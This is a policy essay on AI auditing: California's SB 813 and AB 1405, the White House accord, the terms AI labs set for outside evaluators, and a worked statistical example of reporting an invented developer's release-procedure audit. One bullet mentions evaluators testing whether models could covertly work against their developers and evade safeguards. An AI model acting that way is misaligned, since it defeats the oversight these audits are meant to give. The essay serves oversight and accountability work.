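The first of two California laws signed in September 2026 requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also describes the framework as voluntary.

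SB 813 defines a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Another California law already requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an audit of a release procedure would probably qualify.

SB 813 leaves nearly everything about such an audit open. It does not mention sampling, prescribe a form of conclusion, give the auditor a right of access or require anyone to publish an audit report. A designated organisation must report to the state every year on its methods, governance and funding, but it could do so without disclosing any audit results. The state agency is best placed to fill these gaps, because it must consider existing auditing standards and align its criteria with them where practicable. It could adopt accountants' sampling rules instead of writing its own.

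Developers may commission audits anyway, because the result can help them in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved body had certified its model, unless the injured person proved otherwise. The final version is safer, because under that presumption a clean result based on 25 instances could have made it much harder for a victim to win.

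The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer or conduct covered audits, according to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report an auditor for misconduct, and each audit report must include a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed the law. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft extended this ban to 12 months after the audit, which would have better protected against auditors being lenient with a future employer.

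Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, regards the two laws as groundwork for later audit requirements (MLex, 2026). Audits in Illinois begin on the day California's criteria are due and a year before its register has to exist, so the first Illinois auditors may have to choose their methods without much help from either state.

### The White House accord and the terms for outside evaluators

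On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is voluntary and lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. Reuters reported in October that it does not specify how to conduct the evaluations, so each company can settle the scope, access and publication terms with the evaluators it hires. The accord is unlikely to replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois accepts a federal alternative only if that alternative requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

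Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company for a time. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later that they should have "editorial independence".

In private negotiations, however, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies worried that reports could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

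By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms until it had established a working relationship with them. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

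More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter setting out evaluators' minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that companies can influence reports without editing them, because evaluators know their access depends on the companies' goodwill.

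The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, but it justifies letting them remove particular secrets, not approve whole reports. Anthropic's approval right is especially hard to defend because it applies to new firms, which have the least experience of resisting a large client and the strongest reason to want a second contract. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies consider secret can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. The overlap should be smaller in an audit of procedures, because a figure such as the number of releases without a sign-off would embarrass a company but hardly help a rival build a better model.

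The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how such terms work in practice. Researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data, and a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit. A random sample drawn on the first day would have come from an incomplete list. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report. The researchers also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They praised the access they eventually received, but acknowledged that they had considered the risk of deterring other companies from inviting outsiders after an incident when making judgement calls about writing and redacting the report.

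OpenAI also supplied free computing for the investigation, worth about $400,000 according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. That is within the range *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates for an entire audit at its lowest assurance level. An independent organisation would struggle to pay that much itself, so free computing may be the only practical option for now, but it gives the company another thing it could withhold from an evaluator it disliked. A shared fund that all developers paid into would reduce that dependence.

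### OpenAI's terms of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for the first phase of its programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect it.
- METR will carry out two assessments of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, one on alignment and one on monitoring.
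- Transluce will look for omissions and possible improvements in OpenAI's alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish what it discovers.

Depending on the task, the evaluators may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, technical documents and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible. OpenAI says the programme supports its commitment under the White House accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. However, as ITPro describes them, the four projects mostly examine models and the quality of tests and safeguards. ITPro does not describe any of them as checking how often staff carried out a required step, so a missing sign-off could go unnoticed.

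Critics told NPR that the terms fall far short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

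OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to talk to people not on the list and can get company statements about things they have learned informally.

A pre-approved list of employees has the same weakness as a company-supplied list of releases. Suppose ten of 200 employees know that a colleague has been skipping a safety step. An auditor who interviews 20 employees at random has a 66% chance of interviewing at least one of the ten. If the company chooses the 20, nobody can calculate the chance, and it may be zero. Evaluators have the right to ask for other people, but that helps only if they already suspect whom to ask for. OpenAI could address much of the criticism by letting evaluators draw some interviewees at random from the relevant teams, without opening every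 Slack channel to them.

Even with better access for outsiders, companies may not act on what they find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* reviewed 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response that the company publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly or without crediting the evaluator, so the true share without a response is probably lower, but outsiders cannot know by how much. The EU regulation provides a template for a separate report on how a platform has implemented the auditor's recommendations. The Illinois act requires the auditor to include any recommendations for better compliance, but its audit rules do not require the developer to respond to them.

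## How to report the results: the invented developer's audit report

Most of the laws and agreements described so far leave the layout of the report to the auditor, and the same test results can produce very different reports. Suppose the invented developer's auditor tests ten randomly chosen instances of each of the 12 steps. Of the 120 instances, 117 pass. The other three are deviations, all of them releases without the biosecurity specialist's signature. One sentence could sum this up:

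> The auditor tested 120 instances of the release procedure, and 97.5% passed.

The sentence is accurate, but it doesn't tell readers that the procedure has a weak point or what it is. Adding that the overall deviation rate is at most 6.3%, at 95% confidence, would make the sentence more careful, but readers still wouldn't learn about the weak point.

### One row for each step

The auditor should instead publish the counts for each step. In this variant of the example, outside testing is due only when a new version is clearly more capable than the last, so the population is 564 instances rather than 600. Asterisks mark the steps that the auditor classed as critical before testing.

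| Step | Due | Not applicable | Tested | Passed | Deviations | Not tested | Releases that may have lacked the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests* | 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 | Up to 11 |
| Written risk assessment | 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 | Up to 11 |
| Biological-safeguard sign-off* | 50 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 40 | 5 to 31 |
| Cybersecurity sign-off* | 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 | Up to 11 |
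| Loss-of-control sign-off* | 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 | Up to 11 |
| Data-protection review | 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 | Up to 11 |
| Review of access to the model | 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 | Up to 11 |
| Outside testing | 14 | 36 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 | Up to 2 |
| Withdrawal plan | 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 | Up to 11 |
| Monitoring plan | 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 | Up to 11 |
| Release notes | 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 | Up to 11 |
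| Final approval* | 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 | Up to 11 |
| All steps | 564 | 36 | 120 | 117 | 3 | 444 | |

Two notes belong under the table. The 36 "not applicable" results are for releases in which the new version was no more capable than the previous one, and the auditor read the test results for all 36. The auditor found evidence for every instance in the sample, so the 444 "not tested" instances were all outside it.

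The last column gives 95% limits, two-sided for the failing step and one-sided for the others. The usual formulas for a large population would give slightly wider limits, with a deviation rate of 7% to 65% for the sign-off and up to 26% for each clean step. ICD10monitor, a website about medical billing, works through the same figures for a doctor with three faulty claims in a sample of ten. The error rate in the sample is 30%, but the rate among all the doctor's claims of that type could be from 6.7% to 65.2%.

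Ten instances are too few to establish that a critical step worked, since a tolerable deviation rate of 5% requires 31 instances without a deviation. The auditor should describe the four other critical steps as "no deviations found" and keep "operated effectively" for steps with enough evidence. The auditor also can't calculate a complete-pass rate from the table, because they sampled a different set of releases for each step.

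The text around the table should explain how the auditor chose the sample. FAEC's *Good Practices for Quality Assurance Reviewers* (2021), a guide for reviewers of US government audits, recommends reporting whether the sample was statistical, why the auditor chose that method, how the sample's size compared with the population's, and whether the results apply to the whole population. If the auditor had picked the ten releases by hand, the auditor would have to omit the table's last column and warn readers against drawing conclusions about the other 40. FAEC based its advice on the 2018 edition of the government's auditing standards. The main changes listed in GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024) concern quality management and financial audits, so the advice probably still holds.

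### Fixing severity before testing

The auditor classed five steps as critical before seeing any results. Food-safety audits show why such labels matter. BRCGS's *Global Standard Food Safety Issue 9, Part III*, which sets out rules for certifying food factories, bases a factory's grade on how many critical, major and minor failures the auditor finds. (Issue 10 is now the latest version, according to LRQA, a certification firm.) A failure is critical if it breaches a food safety or legal requirement in a critical way, major if it casts significant doubt on whether the product conforms, and minor if a clause is not fully met but the product is not in doubt.

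Under these rules, the three missing signatures could lead to almost any grade, depending on whether the auditor labels them minor, major or critical. Three minor failures would earn an AA, the top grade. One major failure would earn a B. Three major failures, or a single critical one, would mean no certificate. An auditor who labeled the failures after seeing the results, with the client in the room, could pick the labels that produce a particular grade.

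BRCGS limits this freedom. An auditor who finds repeated minor failures against one clause should consider recording them as a major failure, and may not merge a large number of them into a single minor one. Managers at the certification body, not the auditor, review the findings and award the grade.

The developer's auditor can go further, because the 12 steps are known in advance. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends pre-registration, which means writing down the questions, measures and criteria for success before any results are in. For the developer, this document would list the critical steps and define a deviation for each, including whether a signature dated an hour after release counts as one. HUD OIG's *Attribute Sampling* (2024), guidance from the US housing department's watchdog, likewise has auditors define the population and an exception before testing.

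### When one failure should decide the conclusion

The auditor also needs a rule for drawing one conclusion from 12 rows. The table below compares several rules on the same sample and on an imaginary sample in which the specialist never signed.

| Rule | Three of ten signatures missing | All ten signatures missing |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 steps | 97.5% | 92% |
| Sign-off counts five times as much as any other step | 91% | 69% |
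| Sign-off makes up half of the score | 85% | 50% |
| A deviation in any critical step decides the conclusion | Negative | Negative |

A plain average would give the developer 92% even if nobody had ever checked the biological safeguards. Weighting the steps does little to fix this. If the sign-off carries a share w of the total weight, the score for the actual sample is 1 − 0.3w. That score falls below a pass mark of 80% only if w exceeds two-thirds, which leaves less than a third for the other 11 steps together. A developer that could negotiate the weights could therefore nearly always find a set that let it pass.

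The last rule is a veto, which suits steps whose failure can't be offset by success elsewhere. Publishing release notes on time, for example, doesn't make up for leaving a filter unchecked. BRCGS also uses a veto. One critical failure blocks certification, and a factory that is already certified loses its certificate immediately. The EU's platform audits apply the same rule to every obligation. As with the complete-pass rate, limiting the veto to a short list of critical steps prevents late release notes from causing a negative conclusion.

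Under a veto, a developer can benefit from being tested less. If only one of 50 releases lacks a signature, a sample of ten has a 20% chance of including it, whereas reading all 50 is certain to find it. The developer would prefer the smaller sample, and a thorough auditor would seem harsh. Reading every instance of the critical steps solves this problem. That would take 250 checks here, plus ten for each of the other seven steps, for a total of 320 instead of 120.

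If the auditor checks every sign-off, one missing signature in a year would produce a negative conclusion. That standard is strict but fair, because software can block a model's release to users until the signature is on file. For a step that depends on judgement, such as the quality of a risk assessment, the auditor might set a tolerable failure rate above zero. Either way, the report should give the number of failures beside the conclusion.

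The developer should have a chance to show that a finding is wrong before it takes effect, for example by producing a missing signature from another system. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting companies correct factual errors and supply missing evidence at set points. It also proposes documenting their responses and, where appropriate, including them in the final record. Readers can then see what the company disputed and how the auditor answered.

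### Where the deviations fell, and why

The auditor should also check whether the deviations cluster by route, team or period, because a failure confined to one of these can hide inside a row just as a failing step can hide inside a total. Suppose the 120 instances divide equally between two routes to users, three teams and four quarters. If the three deviations had fallen at random, the chance of all three landing in one group would be:

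- in the same step, 0.5%
- in the same quarter, 6%
- in the same team, 11%
- on the same route, 24%

The clustering by step is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence, but clustering by route, team or quarter would be weak evidence. If those three breakdowns are independent, there is a 36% chance that at least one of them puts all three deviations in a single group by luck alone, and an auditor who tries enough breakdowns will usually find one that does.

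A simple precaution is to multiply each probability by the number of breakdowns examined (the Bonferroni correction). With four breakdowns, the probability for steps rises to 2%, which is still low, and the one for teams rises to 42%. The auditor should name the breakdowns in advance and report all of them, including those that showed no pattern. If a surprising pattern appears anyway, the auditor has reason to draw new instances from that group and from the others, because an idea can't be confirmed with the same data that prompted it.

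Results from small groups can also be falsely reassuring. If only two of the ten sampled sign-offs come from one team and both are clean, that team's deviation rate could still be as high as 78%. The report should print "2 of 2" beside the team's name rather than "100%", so that readers can see how little the auditor checked.

The auditor can report the missing signatures themselves without this caution, because no significance test is needed to show that a release lacked a required check. HUD OIG requires auditors to report every material instance of noncompliance as a finding, including those found through sampling.

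The report also needs to give the cause of each deviation. An entry for one of the three might read, "The specialist was travelling at the time of the 12 June release. The procedure names no deputy, and the release software does not check for a signature." If the other two entries give the same cause, the auditor knows to look for more deviations among the 15 releases from weeks when the specialist was away.

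LRQA attributes most recurring failures in food factories to inconsistency, since controls that rely on routine human action tend to drift. Reminders and training might help with that, but they would not help here, because even careful engineers could not get an authorised signature while the only person allowed to sign is on a plane.

Because the auditor found three deviations in a critical step, they should read the other 40 sign-offs before finishing the report. They would find nine more missing signatures, and the report could then give the total as "12" instead of "between 5 and 31".

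### Three drafts of the conclusion

If the developer refuses access to those 40 records, or the auditor runs out of time, the conclusion has to rest on the sample. This draft stays within what the sample can support:

> The biological-safeguard sign-off did not work reliably. The auditor chose 10 of the year's 50 releases at random, and 3 had no signature. At 95% confidence, between 5 and 31 of the 50 releases lacked one. The auditor also checked 10 instances of each of the other 11 steps and found no deviations, but 10 instances are too few to show that a step worked reliably.

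The opening sentence is blunt, but it doesn't depend on the width of the interval. The three releases with missing signatures are already 6% of the year's total, which exceeds the tolerable rate of 5% even if the other 40 releases were all signed. The draft also compares the number of failures with the number of cases examined and with the whole population. Under an older government auditing standard, reproduced by ACE Project, auditors should give at least one of these comparisons so that readers can judge how common the problem is.

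An overstated version would be:

> The developer followed its release procedure 97.5% of the time, and its safety controls are effective.

The 97.5% is a share of individual steps. The auditor didn't measure how often the developer completed every step that was due, which is what following the release procedure requires. The word "effective" is false for the sign-off and unproven for everything else. It also suggests that the controls reduce risk, which the auditor didn't test.

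A newspaper might prefer this version:

> The developer released 30% of its models without protection against biological weapons.

The 30% comes from a sample of ten releases, and the true figure could be half or twice as large. "Models" is also wrong, because many of the 50 releases were updates. The worst error is "without protection", because the filters may have worked even though no specialist signed to confirm it. The auditor can write that three releases "went out without the required check on the filters", but would need logs or a test of those versions to write that the filters were off.

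The auditor should be equally careful about motive. "Engineers ignored the rule" implies that they knew about the rule and chose to break it. A missing signature can't establish that, though interviews and messages might.

### Repairs during the audit

Suppose the developer learns of the problem in November, while the auditor is still working. It appoints a deputy and changes the release software to block any version without a signature. The report should describe this repair but leave the year's result unchanged. BRCGS grades a factory on the failures found during the audit, even though the factory must correct them before it receives a certificate. After a critical failure, the factory needs a new full audit, no sooner than 28 days later.

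A release that went out unsigned counts as a deviation even if someone signs it later. The specialist can still test the filters on every unsigned version that remains in use, which would show whether the missing check had left users with a faulty filter. Her results belong in the report under their own heading.

Results from before and after the repair need separate rows. If the auditor tested 11 releases after the repair, found all of them signed and added them to the original ten, the deviation rate would drop from 30% to 14% even though nothing about the earlier releases had changed.

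The 11 clean releases would be some evidence that the repair worked. If the sign-off were still failing 24% of the time, as it did over the whole year, the chance of 11 passes in a row would be 4.9%. At about one release a week, collecting them would take until the end of January. But the specialist might be at her desk throughout, and then the old procedure would probably have produced the same run. A better test is to submit a harmless dummy version without a signature and see whether the software blocks it. The auditor should repeat this test on every route by which a model can reach users.

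BRCGS separates correcting the immediate problem from preventing its return, and has the next year's auditor check both. The developer's audit report could do the same by listing last year's findings with the current state of each. It should clearly label the developer's own account of its repairs. GAO's *Reporting Standards for Performance Audits* requires auditors to obtain the views of responsible officials, and the developer's account would fit under that requirement.

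### Comparing one year with the next

Readers will want to know whether the developer has improved, but small samples rarely show this. Suppose this year's sample of ten has three missing signatures and next year's sample of ten has one. If nothing had changed and the four missing signatures were split at random between the two samples, the second would have at most one of them 29% of the time.

A change in the mix of steps can mislead even an auditor who reads every record. Suppose the developer decides that next year only clearly more capable versions will need the biological-safeguard sign-off. It also adds an automated check to every release. The complete results for the two years are:

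| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Biological-safeguard sign-off | 38 of 50 (76.0%) | 14 of 20 (70.0%) |
| All other steps | 514 of 514 (100%) | 567 of 570 (99.5%) |
| Total | 552 of 564 (97.9%) | 581 of 590 (98.5%) |

Both rows got worse, yet the total improved, a reversal statisticians call Simpson's paradox. The total improved because the developer required the sign-off, the step most likely to fail, less often. Sign-offs made up 9% of the instances in the first year and only 3% in the second.

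The auditor can remove the effect by applying the second year's pass rates to the first year's mix. That gives (50 × 0.700 + 514 × 0.995) / 564, or 96.9%, a fall of one percentage point. This adjusted figure is better than the raw total, but comparing the same step across years is simpler and more informative.

Even that comparison needs care, because the sign-off now covers a different group of releases. Missing signatures fell from 12 to six, but another 30 releases no longer needed one, so the number that went out without a biosecurity signature tripled from 12 to 36. Dropping the requirement for minor updates may have been sensible. The report should show the "due" and "not applicable" columns for both years and explain the change before comparing percentages.

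### Public and confidential versions

A developer could object that so much detail helps attackers. If the public report explained that nobody checks the biological filters while a particular specialist is travelling, an attacker might wait until she is away. Homewood and colleagues cite a case in which an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to get into cloud storage belonging to the bank Capital One, exposing sensitive data. The insider didn't need a published report, but the case shows that attackers can exploit a finding that hasn't been fixed.

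The auditor can meet this objection by writing more than one version. Besides the full report for the board and a summary for the public, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a lightly redacted version for other employees and relevant government bodies. The full report on the invented developer would include the release dates, the specialist's travel, the routes tested and the software settings. The public version could omit these details until the repair is complete. It could still print the whole table, because knowing that three of ten signatures were missing would help an attacker very little.

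Redactions create a problem of their own. Homewood and colleagues warn that readers may suspect a company of using them to obscure unfavourable findings, and Facebook's assessments gave readers good reason for that suspicion. The public version should therefore end with a statement such as this:

> This version omits four passages, three on the causes of deviations and one on software settings, totaling about two pages. It omits no figures from the results table and no critical findings.

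The length matters because a single redaction can cover 40 pages. The auditor should sign the statement, since a company that wants to hide a finding may misreport what it has removed. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests arbitration when the two sides disagree about a passage, and the statement could record how many disputes went to arbitration.

Another objection is that publishing a list of steps encourages box-ticking. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Goodhart's law, which holds that people tend to optimise a measure once it becomes a target. The specialist could pass the check in her row of the table by signing every form from the airport without testing anything. Staff might also neglect the seven steps that can't trigger a negative conclusion.

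A better table won't remove this problem, but auditors can reduce it by spending less of their time on paperwork. BRCGS expects auditors to spend about half of an audit in production areas, watching the work, interviewing staff and checking documents there. It also requires at least one unannounced audit every three years, and marks the grade from such an audit with a plus sign. The developer's report could similarly state for each step whether the auditor watched anyone perform it and whether staff knew the auditor was coming.

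The report may also need correcting after publication. If someone finds a 51st release that was missing from the register, every limit in the last column applies to an incomplete list. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes stating the assumptions behind each finding and having the finding lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. For this report, the main assumption would be that the register contains every release, and a reader who learned of a missing release would know which conclusions to discard.

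### What readers take from an audit report

Some evidence supports the objection that a 12-row table will confuse the public. *Perceptions and misperceptions regarding the unqualified auditor's report* (Gray, Turner and colleagues, 2011) describes focus groups with finance chiefs, bankers, analysts, non-professional investors and auditors about the standard report on a company's accounts. Users of the accounts valued the audit but did not read the whole report. Users, the people who prepare accounts and even auditors were unsure what level of assurance the report gave. *Auditor's report needs significant changes* (2012), a university's article about the research, describes such reports as often misunderstood or not read at all.

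In *Investors', Auditors', and Lenders' Understanding of the Message Conveyed*, Asare (2012) gave auditors, bankers and non-professional investors information about a hypothetical company, along with a standard audit report. The bankers and investors considered the report more important than the auditors did for assessing the risk of fraud. A clean opinion may therefore reassure readers more than the auditor intended.

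Both studies concern the standard wording of financial audit reports, so they are only indirect evidence about pass rates and tables. But if bankers don't finish a short standard report, few people will study the seventh column of a table about AI releases. That is a reason to put the failing step in the report's first sentence and keep the table for those who want to check it. Replacing the table with "97.5%" would be simpler, but it would mislead readers who would otherwise just have an incomplete picture.

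The auditor can test the wording before publication, for example by asking a dozen people outside the company to read the opening paragraph and estimate how many of the 50 releases might have gone out without the biological-safeguard check. Someone who had read only "97.5% passed" would probably guess one or two. If the dozen readers also guess one or two, the auditor should rewrite the paragraph.
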